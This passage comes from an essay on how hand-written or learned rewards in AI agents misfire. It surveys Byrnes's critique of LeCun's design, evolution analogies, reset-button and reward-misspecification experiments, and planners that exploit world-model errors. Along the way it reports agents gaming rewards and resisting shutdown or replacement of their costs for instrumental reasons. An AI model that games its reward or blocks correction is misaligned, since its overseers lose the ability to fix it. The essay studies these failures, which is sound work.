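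The result is different if the errors are rare and very large. Suppose one plan in a thousand leads to a state where the detector is blind, and the planner always rates such a plan best. A planner that compares 10 plans will choose a blind-spot plan about 1 per cent of the time. With 100 plans the figure is nearly 10 per cent, with 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 per cent, so a longer search makes the outcome worse. Whether a better planner is safer or more dangerous therefore depends largely on how common and how large the errors are in unfamiliar states, and tests on familiar states reveal little about that.

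The calculation also assumes that each plan has a separate error. On the hot day, every route through the hall shares the same failed sensor, so comparing thousands of them adds little to the error. But because LeCun's system is differentiable, its planner could keep adjusting a plan in whatever direction lowered the cost, rather than sampling plans blindly. This could make the plan safer or make the mistake worse.

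The motorway driving policy that LeCun helped train compounded an error in this way. The error was in the world model's prediction rather than the hand-written cost, but a plan's cost depends on both.

### Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's design

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in 2023 that a frozen detector trained on people's ratings would probably not make LeCun's agent kind. He imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip. The people are delirious and keep thanking the agent, and a detector for praise and happiness might give the scene an excellent score. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, though the agent would not necessarily set out to do this. He does not want heroin himself, although it would presumably feel good, and an agent likewise acts on what it has learned to expect.

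Byrnes's technical point is that the agent depends on two trained networks, and both have to judge unfamiliar states that the agent seeks out. The frozen detector has to score whatever the agent brings about. In his example, an agent that gets good scores from watching films of happy people begins to edit its own films. It might discover that certain odd textures score far higher than any real face. Neuroscientists have searched in a similar way for images that excite a monkey's neurons, but here the agent would be searching for images that raise its own detector's score.

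The critic has to predict the intrinsic cost of plans that the agent has never tried. If the agent can generate very strange plans, the critic will probably predict far too low a cost for a few of them. The agent could not distinguish these plans from excellent ones, since both would have an unusually low predicted cost.

The critic's mistakes are easier to correct than the frozen detector's. If a plan turns out to have a higher intrinsic cost than the critic predicted, the critic can learn from the difference, though only after the agent has carried out the plan. The detector can't learn this way because the agent treats its score as the true result.

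A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost works on learned features, not raw video. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this but was unsure what LeCun intended and had not wanted to pursue every interpretation. The objection weakens the film-editing example, because a good encoder would discard most fine texture, and a good world model would represent a film of a happy person differently from a happy person in the room. But the detector would still have to treat the two differently, and it might not unless the people who labelled its training examples had seen both.

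Learned features also bring back the problem of a cost that stays fixed while its encoder keeps learning. Suppose the delivery robot's cost depends on a single feature that indicates people nearby. After another month of training, the encoder splits that signal equally between two features. The cost still uses only the first, so a true risk of 0.5 counts as 0.25. The crowded route now costs 4.5 and the detour costs 5, so the robot drives into the crowd even though the day is mild and the sensor works. The robot's predictions may be just as accurate as before, so engineers who monitored only prediction errors would not notice the problem.

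Byrnes also objects to some terms that would be easy to write. A hunger term gives an agent a reason to stop anyone from unplugging its charger, and a pain term gives it a reason to avoid people who might damage it. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

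In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some social animals, they argued, but engineers need not give it to machines. Their argument addresses the fear that an intelligent machine would want power for its own sake, but not the case Byrnes describes, in which an agent would resist people only because resistance kept its other costs low. How serious that risk is depends on how far ahead the agent plans and what its world model covers. For example, a robot that plans ten seconds ahead and has no concept of being switched off would have no reason to guard its charger.

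Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn. He also thinks that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, lead to the same problem. Byrnes argues that people with hunger, pain and curiosity can be kind because they also have social instincts. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but says nobody knows what those lines are.

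### What evolution is evidence of

So far the argument has used animals only as illustrations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues against building superhuman AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases them as saying that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. They argue that it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

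*And it was surprisingly good* explains an example in which aliens who studied human evolution might work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. They would then predict a taste for bear fat with honey and salt flakes, which fits that description at least as well as ice cream does. The writer tried the mixture and liked it, so the aliens would have been right about the kind of food people enjoy and wrong only about which example would become popular. This is encouraging for engineers, who often need to know only the direction in which a drive will misfire, but less so if one unforeseen example could do great harm.

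The book is mainly about machines whose drives nobody writes. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that developers cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they train it on outward measures such as human approval. The AI may then acquire some internal preference that differs from human flourishing as much as sucralose differs from sugar. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares today's developers to natural selection rather than to engineers who design a machine for a purpose. LeCun, by contrast, proposes that engineers design the intrinsic cost. They would know what the basic drives were because they had written them, but they would not know what the critic or a trained detector had learned.

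Several writers dispute that human evolution was a failure. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, compares selection to a moth breeder who keeps only pale moths. The breeder selects for paleness, and the fitness of the genes for paleness measures how strongly he favours them. Sotala argues that selection likewise favoured particular human traits, such as wanting sex, wanting children and looking after them, and that people still have those traits. He considers contraception a poor example of failure because people limited their families long before modern methods existed. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

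In an exchange with a reader, Sotala accepted that a drive keeps working as before when conditions change, even if it no longer serves the purpose it arose for. He rejected the stronger claim that evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its intended goal that it becomes practically unrecognizable. The argument about hand-written costs needs only the weaker claim. The delivery robot has exactly the cost its engineers gave it, and the cost works on the hot day just as it did before.

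Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures evolution's success by population. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, which he counts as an enormous success. Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. A gene that slightly helped its carriers while harming everyone's reproduction could spread until the species died out.

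Even by Cannell's measure, the success may not reassure an engineer. He says the mechanisms that keep people's behaviour in line with reproduction fail in many individuals, perhaps most, but this does not matter for the species. A company with a million delivery robots could not dismiss the ones that drove into crowds just because the rest worked well.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes a different lesson from evolution, that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He argues that human abilities grew so fast for reasons specific to evolution. Animals in each generation carry out billions of steps of learning and lose the results when they die, while selection only slightly changes the mix of genes. Once people could pass on much more of what they learned, progress became much faster. AI systems already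 learn from a vast store of human knowledge, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that an episode can still be a useful comparison after it has been fully explained, and that Pope's standard would rule out most historical analogies. The dispute matters little to whether a machine's cost fails on a hot day, because that failure requires no leap in ability.

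In another argument from evolution, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has claimed that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines this view. Even if Hendrycks is wrong about where AI systems' drives will come from, a drive that engineers chose deliberately could still misfire.

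### Designers compared with selection

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and AI training differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of their supplements, notes that today's AIs learn from artificial tasks and human writing, and have never had to find mates or cooperate in a band of hunter-gatherers. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals for a trait than like natural selection. Breeders can look at each generation and change course, but they also cause unintended harm, as when they bred dogs for flat faces and produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

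Byrnes thinks evolution is too loose an analogy for predicting what a particular kind of AI will do, and replaces it with a story that fits LeCun's design much better. A designer called Ev, who is clever but not all-knowing, creates humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as pain and a liking for sweetness. She tests them in their surroundings, adjusts the design until they do well, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds them eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking hormonal birth control. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it.

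Byrnes sees many of these surprises as cases where people gained knowledge and technology and used them to satisfy their drives more directly, with fentanyl as an extreme example. He adds that individuals often resist such temptations, and that present technology is poor at imitating human company. The thought experiment shows that deliberately writing and testing the drives would not have been enough to prevent the misfires people actually have, though it can't show how often a designer's drives would misfire.

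One objection is that Ev was careless, since anyone who gave people a taste for sugar could have guessed that they would learn to make more of it. Byrnes hopes engineers will do better, but replies that such outcomes are easier to see afterwards, and that an AI able to invent things would have far more options than its designers could consider.

Engineers have advantages over natural selection. They can consider how a heatwave will affect the robot's infrared sensor, test it in a heated room, and add a camera if it fails. If they miss the problem and one robot hits someone, they can change every other robot within days. Selection cannot anticipate problems and needs many generations to change a complex drive. Engineers can also write a cost in terms of people and injuries, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured those who cared about it.

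Natural selection had one advantage over engineers, who usually test for the dangers they can think of. It acted on drives over whole lifetimes, in real surroundings and in enormous numbers of animals, and every cause of death affected the result, including those an engineer might not have thought of.

Engineers also need access to the agent to revise its intrinsic cost. Taken literally, LeCun's rule that this cost must be immutable would prevent them from correcting it, so they would need a protected way to replace it. An agent that planned far enough ahead might try to block the replacement, because it would judge the results by its current cost. Byrnes considers close supervision the most important difference between engineers and Ev, who was away for 100,000 years. But he doubts that people could supervise every step if AI systems were making discoveries faster than people could follow.

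In a 2022 passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its bad goals. This applies especially well to LeCun's agent. When its world model makes a wrong prediction, the next observation shows the error and training reduces it, but no observation shows that the intrinsic cost overlooks some kind of harm. The agent could therefore become steadily better at finding plans while the cost remained just as flawed, unless people noticed the flaw and changed the cost.

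### Four predictions

Each kind of misfire suggests something that an experimenter could check in a machine with a hand-written cost.

To test the effect of an exaggerated cue, an experimenter could reward an agent for smiles and let it control an animated face. If the reward has no upper limit, the agent should settle on a face that scores higher than any photograph of a real person but that people do not consider happier. The prediction fails if the highest-scoring face has an ordinary smile.

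A robot with a drive for human company might have to choose between a person in the next room and a nearby television showing faces. If its detector scores the two about equally, the robot would probably go to the television, because getting there takes less energy. The television would be an empty cue, since it shows faces but provides no company. If engineers add a check that the screen cannot pass, such as one for body heat, the robot would probably return to the person.

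Changing a robot's battery could test what happens when the payoff of a drive changes. Lead-acid batteries last longest when they stay fully charged, while lithium-ion batteries age faster at full charge. Suppose engineers give a robot with a lead-acid battery a hunger term that assigns a cost to any charge below 100 per cent, and later fit a lithium-ion battery. The gauge would still be accurate, but the robot would probably keep charging to 100 per cent and wear out the new battery sooner than an identical robot that stops at 80 per cent. It probably wouldn't change this habit as the battery deteriorated, because the gauge shows charge only as a percentage of whatever capacity is left.

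To test direct relief, the experimenter could let a robot cover its own heat sensor. The robot should do this whenever its world model predicts that covering the sensor will lower the reading and take less energy than moving away from the heat. An otherwise identical robot that has never learned what covering the sensor does should move away instead. If both robots behave this way, learning more about its own body would make the first robot less safe.

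## Experiments with designed rewards in unforeseen situations

Researchers have tested parts of the argument in simulated worlds, but nobody has run these four tests on a complete agent of LeCun's kind. Most of the simulated experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so designers can get either one wrong in the same ways. Many of these agents learn a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. They have no world model and do not plan.

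### A drive with a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested direct relief on a hand-written drive that looked safe because no agent could earn much from it. The agents moved around DoorKey, a small grid where they had up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal quickly earned a task reward close to 1, and slower agents earned less. The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the matching event occurs. The combined drive is

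D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and at each step the agent gains whatever D falls by, or loses whatever it rises by.

The drive starts at 0.75. Picking up the key takes one need from 0.5 to 0, which pays 0.25. If that need then grows back to 0.25, the agent loses 0.0625 on the way, and picking up the key again only returns the same 0.0625. Over a whole episode the values in between cancel out,

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

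Since D is never negative, the needs can't pay more than 0.75 in total.

In some runs, agents had a reset action that set all three needs to zero and did nothing else. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75 at once, which is the most an agent can earn without reaching the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, also earns a task reward of about 0.98. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46, even after slightly discounting later rewards. The best routes used the reset once or twice. Agents therefore had a reason to use the reset, but no reason to give up on the goal.

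| Task | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor (fetch a key, open a locked door, pick up a ball) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The trained DoorKey agents pressed the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14 per cent for a policy that chose at random among the seven actions. Their other choices were close to random too. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Even occasional presses kept their needs low, so they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from the needs. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal by chance at some point, usually early in training, but very few improved at reaching it.

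The reward still favoured solving the task, so the failure lay in learning. Metoyer suspects that frequent small rewards for relief made it hard for the agents to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this. All the agents learned with one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), under nearly identical settings. Another algorithm, or PPO with a weaker push towards random actions, might have succeeded. A planner with an accurate world model would have pressed the button once or twice and walked to the goal. LeCun's agent would plan, but its critic and its fast policy would both have to learn, so it could still have this kind of problem.

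Charging the agents for each press solved the problem in DoorKey.

| Cost per press | Runs solved |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

The result at 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted about 3 successes. Under the same settings, agents with no needs solved 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs but no reset solved all 20. The drive had helped a great deal, but once agents could satisfy it themselves, they did worse than agents with no drive.

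Some agents without the reset misfired differently, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need but brought them no closer to the door. This empty cue became more common as the needs grew faster, appearing in none of 20 runs at the slowest rates and 18 of 20 at a much faster one. It didn't benefit the agents either, because their other two needs stayed near their maximum and they ended up with less than they started with. In KeyCorridor, agents abandoned the habit early in training.

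*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint about two small grid worlds, where the reset was always within reach and usually carried no penalty. Its author wrote down 23 hypotheses in advance and reports that 9 failed, which makes the successes more believable. The paper is good evidence that capping a drive's reward does not by itself stop a learner from exploiting the drive. A natural stopping point, like that of thirst, may offer less protection than it seems to.

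### Rewards selected for fitness

Researchers can also use a search to choose an agent's drives, as Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed in 2010. They defined the best inner reward as the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness, which is the idea behind the formula for R\* that Abrantes and colleagues later adapted. In one simulation, agents increased their fitness only by eating food from boxes, but the boxes held no food for the first half of the agents' lives. The best rewards the search found also favoured opening boxes, so young agents practised a skill that became useful only later. An inner reward can therefore serve fitness better by differing from it, because the agent has limited time to learn.

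Later researchers made the search more powerful. Scott Niekum and colleagues evolved rewards as small computer programs, and Zeyu Zheng and colleagues trained rewards that still helped when the kind of agent or the way the environment worked changed. Neither group examined what happens when the new environment contains a way to cheat.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran two searches for a reward to train agents with. Each candidate reward had four needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Three numbers described each need: its weight, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other drew 120 in 12 rounds, concentrating each round around the candidates that had done best so far. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate on two tasks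 over the whole of training (the area under the learning curve), so fast learners scored higher than slow ones.

The winning rewards then went to a task that neither search had used.

| Reward on the new task | Average success over training | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
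| Winner of the guided search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-written needs from the earlier study | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched drives clearly helped, but the hand-written ones did better. On this task, the hand-written drives responded only to picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start, so their author had in effect specified which events mattered. On one of the two training tasks, however, where they responded to any pickup and any door, they scored 0.073, while the guided search's winner scored 0.349.

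The last test added a reset button to DoorKey. Agents trained there with the reward that won the guided search had an average success of 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. In separate runs, agents with only the task reward averaged 0.286. Before running the searches, Metoyer had published a prediction that learning would collapse if pressing the button at the start of an episode earned the agent reward. Under the winning reward, pressing it earned 0.64. DoorKey was one of the two tasks used to select the reward, so the button was the only new part of the environment.

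Staddon's argument about giant eggs applies here almost unchanged. No candidate reward was tested with a reset during the search, so the search could not favour rewards that withstood one. This experiment shares the earlier one's limits, including the same author and learning algorithm. By the end of training, the agents pressed the button on only about 8 per cent of steps, less often than chance. The experiment also tested only one reward from the search against the reset.

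The score of the guided search's top candidate fell from 0.707 to 0.587 when fresh agents trained on it, and the scores of its other two finalists also fell. The optimizer's curse would produce these drops, because picking the highest scores favors rewards that scored well partly by luck. It can't be the whole explanation, because all three finalists from the random search scored higher on fresh runs.

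### The agent and the television

In a well-known earlier experiment on curiosity, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on a reward for surprise, measured by how badly the agent had predicted what it would see next. In ordinary surroundings this reward leads an agent to explore, because familiar places become predictable and yield little reward. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could not learn to predict the next picture, so changing the channel kept producing reward. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some still found the goal.

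This drive rewards surprise, which normally means that there is something to learn. The television was surprising but offered nothing to learn. Unlike the needs in DoorKey, the drive also has no cap.

Burda and others soon proposed a different measure, in which the agent tries to predict the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network for each thing it sees. The correct answer for a given picture is always the same, so an unpredictable world does not keep the error high, although an endless supply of new pictures still might. Plan2Explore instead rewards disagreement among the predictions of several models. Once the models have all learned that the television's next channel is random, they make similar predictions and the reward fades.

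LeCun's curiosity term could fail in the same way, depending on how it measured uncertainty, because an agent can be unsure either from ignorance or because the outcome is random. Better measures have not fully solved the problem. Metoyer writes that in 2026 Scott Viteri and colleagues constructed an environment where agents that maximise any of several common curiosity rewards acquire less information than they could.

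### Simulated super-stimuli

Burda's television happened to suit a weakness in the agents, whereas *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates what happens when someone adjusts an agent's surroundings to hold its attention. The agent is a crude model of a person, with five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, ranging from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. It goes to the most attractive place it knows for its lowest unmet need and stays there until that need is met or a lower one becomes urgent.

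In a supportive version of the world, the places that look most attractive also satisfy needs fastest. Lehman then added places that look especially attractive to an agent in need of company but satisfy that need slowly, as a social media feed might. The agent spent longer there, and its lower needs ran down again before it could reach the higher ones. The more slowly these places satisfied the need for company, the fewer needs the agent met on average.

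In a further experiment, an automatic search adjusted how attractive, satisfying and common the places for company were. When the search optimized for the agent's engagement, engagement and welfare rose together at first. The search then shifted to many attractive places that barely satisfied the agent, which raised engagement further but lowered welfare. When the search optimized for welfare instead, the places also became very attractive, but the exaggerated cue did no harm because they satisfied the agent quickly.

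These results follow closely from the rules of the simulation, as Lehman accepts. The agent can't learn that a place is disappointing, whereas gull chicks adjust their pecking within days. The simulation is more useful for showing how supernormal stimuli could arise without anyone intending them. The search needed only a measure of engagement, and early on that measure appeared to work.

### When stronger agents do worse

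If planners and learners seek out gaps between a proxy and its purpose, more capable ones should find more gaps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations. They trained networks of different sizes on each one and scored the results with a separate reward that they treated as the true goal.

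| Simulation | Flawed reward | True goal | What larger networks did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway merging | High average speed | Short journeys | Stopped their own cars from joining the motorway |
| Epidemic | Public health and the economy | The same, plus low political cost | Imposed restrictions before people could see a reason for them |
| Blood sugar | Low medical risk | Low cost to the patient | Gave more insulin, at a higher total cost |
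| *Riverraid*, a video game | Staying alive with little shooting | Game score | Survived longer and scored more |

A calculation with invented numbers shows why blocking the slip road earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 metres a second and one is waiting to join. If it merges, everyone slows to 22. If it stays where it is, the average speed of all 21 cars is 500 ÷ 21, or about 23.8. The flawed reward therefore favours leaving one driver stuck indefinitely. Smaller networks let cars merge, and only the larger ones learned to block them for the higher score.

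In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. A designer who extrapolated from tests on small agents would have had no warning of these sudden falls. In most cases the designed rewards were still positively correlated with their goals, even in the behaviour of agents that exploited the difference between the two.

The count of five depends on what one accepts as the true goal. In the blood sugar simulation, the flawed reward measured the patient's health and the true one measured the bill, so many patients would prefer the behavior counted as a misfire. The traffic case is more convincing because nobody wants a motorway that people cannot join. Pan and colleagues also introduced the flaws deliberately, so their results don't show how often engineers make such mistakes by accident.

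In the same year, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy reward as hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. They proved that if an agent can adopt any policy, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The proof doesn't establish how large the loss would be or whether an agent would find such a change, so experiments are still necessary.

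### Audits of hand-written rewards

Audits can show how often skilled people write flawed rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to teach simulated cars to drive, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They devised eight checks for a reward, and most of the rewards they tested failed each of the first three.

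One check is whether a reward describes how to drive instead of what driving should achieve. At least 13 of the 19 publications had rewards with such terms, for example for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually a sign of good driving, but when good driving matters most, the penalty could do harm, because it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

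Another check asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose that a completed trip earns 10, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns nothing. A car that crashes with probability p expects

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. This reward would rather have a car that crashes on one trip in twelve than a car that never leaves the garage. The numbers are invented, but each looks reasonable on its own, and the mistake appears only when one works out what they imply together.

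Knox and colleagues recommend forms of extra reward that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Metoyer's experiments suggest a limit to such guarantees, because the agents failed to learn to solve the task even though solving it remained the best policy.

The audit also found that researchers commonly adjust a reward by trial and error until their agents behave well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth, Bradley Knox and colleagues used simulations to show that a reward can become overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works poorly with another. They saw the same problem when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, although an agent maximises total reward over time. An engineer who tuned an intrinsic cost this way could end up with numbers that suited the current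 planner but failed with a better one.

Researchers have followed up these audits by trying to measure the mismatch. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely a reward's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, but warns that the score will mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones. Earlier, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that the agent should treat a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted.

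Language models now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a model writes several rewards as computer code, trains an agent on each, and revises the best. In one round, all eight rewards for a button-pressing task ran without errors, but the success rates of the agents trained on them ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

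Agents could score highly without doing what people wanted. Two of the researchers judged the movements of simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl, and compared their judgments with the benchmark's hand-written reward. Of 67 trained policies, nine received more than three-quarters of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted robots to hop backwards or rock in place, and these received comparable scores. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. With only two raters, the study is weak evidence about subtle differences in behaviour, but two are enough to identify a failure as obvious as rocking in place instead of walking.

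### Planners that exploit their world models

The experiments closest to LeCun's design use planners whose world models, called joint-embedding models, predict abstract descriptions instead of images. In the studies below, the cost is the distance between the predicted state and a goal, with no hand-written drives, so errors that come from the world model alone are easier to see.

Engineers usually judge a world model by its average error, which can be a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans a planner considers limits its loss. If no gap exceeds Δ, the chosen plan can cost at most 2Δ more than the best one, because at worst the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by Δ and overestimates the best plan's cost by Δ. But if a model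 predicts the costs of 999 plans perfectly and underestimates one by 5, its average error is only 0.005. If that plan really costs 11 and the best plan costs 7, the planner will pick the wrong one because its predicted cost is 6.

An error that affects every action equally leaves their ranking unchanged, so it does no such damage. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates this shared error from errors in the differences between actions. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In those cases, the usual accuracy measure mostly reflected error that had no effect on the planner's choice.

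Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that a planner can make its plans worse by adjusting them too many times. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, and its planner adjusted each plan up to 90 times to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. At 720 moments along the way, the researchers carried out the plans and measured the real result. The first 10 adjustments reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 adjustments it was 22.8, but after 90 it had risen to 23.4, even though the predicted error kept falling.

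They then tested whether the same world model could pick the best of eight plans, and whether this depended on where the plans came from. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Source of the plans | Model picks the best | Average underestimate of error | Real error of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long search by the planner | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements from training | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
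| A network trained to suggest routes to the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model could distinguish good plans from bad ones until the planner searched for plans that the model scored highly. After that, the model's choices were no better than chance. Recorded movements were easy to judge but often led the wrong way, because nobody had made them for the current goal. With 100 suggestions from the trained network and no further adjustment, the real error fell to 20.2, which was lower than at any stage of the planner's search.

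LeCun also wants agents to plan at several levels, which gives a planner more room to exploit errors. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), unrelated to the questionnaire of the same name on mismatched lifestyles, Niccoló Caselli and colleagues added a higher level to an existing planner for pushing a block into position. The higher level chose intermediate goals and the original planner tried to reach them. On tasks of medium length, adding the higher level reduced success from 52.7 per cent to 38.7 per cent. When the researchers instead took intermediate goals from real recordings, success was about 73 per cent, so most of the failures came from the goals the higher level chose.

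In the forecasts, movements taken from recordings had an error of 0.081 at the intermediate goal and 0.216 at the end. Movements chosen by the planner had an error of 0.347 at the intermediate goal and only 0.011 at the end. The planner had found sequences that seemed to finish almost exactly at the target but passed through a halfway state that was little use to the robot. Keeping the search close to recorded movements raised success to 48.7 per cent, and to 64.0 per cent when the robot also kept to its original list of intermediate goals, although keeping to the list made results worse on the longest tasks. The researchers used a small model and note that others have had much better results with a larger one.

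The motorway driving policy that LeCun helped train had the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes training a model on the states where it is likely to be most wrong, but engineers first have to find those states.

So far, the failures in these planning experiments have been limited to a robot not crossing a maze or leaving a block in the wrong place. Nobody has repeated the experiments with an objective that includes a guardrail, which would depend on the same forecasts.

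## Ways to limit misfiring

Natural selection can correct a misfire that keeps reducing how many descendants animals leave, though usually slowly. Engineers have proposed faster remedies for machines, but most of them work against only some kinds of misfire.

### Egg rejection in cuckoo hosts

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. According to *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, the cuckoo chick usually throws out all the host's own young. A bird that will sit on anything egg-shaped can therefore lose its whole brood.

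Many cuckoo hosts have evolved a further check and reject eggs that look unlike their own, much as the gut provides a check on sweet taste. In *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species*, researchers put a blue model egg in each of 56 nests. Great reed warblers rejected it 93 per cent of the time and Oriental reed warblers 66 per cent. Blue eggs are easy to spot, though. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* cites studies in which the species rejected nearly every egg that looked unlike its own, but only some of those that matched closely. Rejection also favours cuckoos that lay better copies, as *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* explains, so the hosts' check has to keep improving.

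Birds learn part of their defence against foreign eggs. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports on great reed warblers in an area of Hungary where cuckoos lay in about 64 per cent of their nests. First-time breeders rarely rejected foreign eggs, and older birds did so more often. The older birds had probably learned what their own eggs look like, though having had more chances to see cuckoos could also explain the difference.

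A host can also throw out its own egg by mistake. In 1996 Nick Davies and colleagues estimated that reed warblers should reject cuckoo eggs that closely match their own only where cuckoos lay in more than about a fifth to two-fifths of nests. Below that rate, mistaken rejections would do more harm than the cuckoos. Such harm may be unusual, as *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* reports that most studies have found none. This may be why some species still reject foreign eggs even though cuckoos no longer lay in their nests.

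A calculation with invented numbers shows how long a new check on misfiring, such as rejecting cuckoo eggs, can take to spread. Suppose cuckoos lay in a fifth of nests, birds that accept a cuckoo egg raise none of their own young in that nest, and birds that reject it raise full broods in every nest. Rejecters then leave 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as many young as accepters. If one bird in a thousand starts out as a rejecter and the habit passes perfectly from parent to young, rejecters make up half the population after about 31 generations. If cuckoos use only 2 per cent of nests, this takes about 340 generations.

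Even a reliable way of spotting cuckoo eggs doesn't help once the cuckoo has hatched. In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put a single blackbird chick, about as big as a young cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo, but they brought it as much when a loudspeaker beside it played a cuckoo chick's calls, which sound like a whole brood begging.

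### Treating the written reward as evidence

Selection acts only after hosts have lost their young. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, is meant to make an agent cautious before it does any harm. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass, but doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

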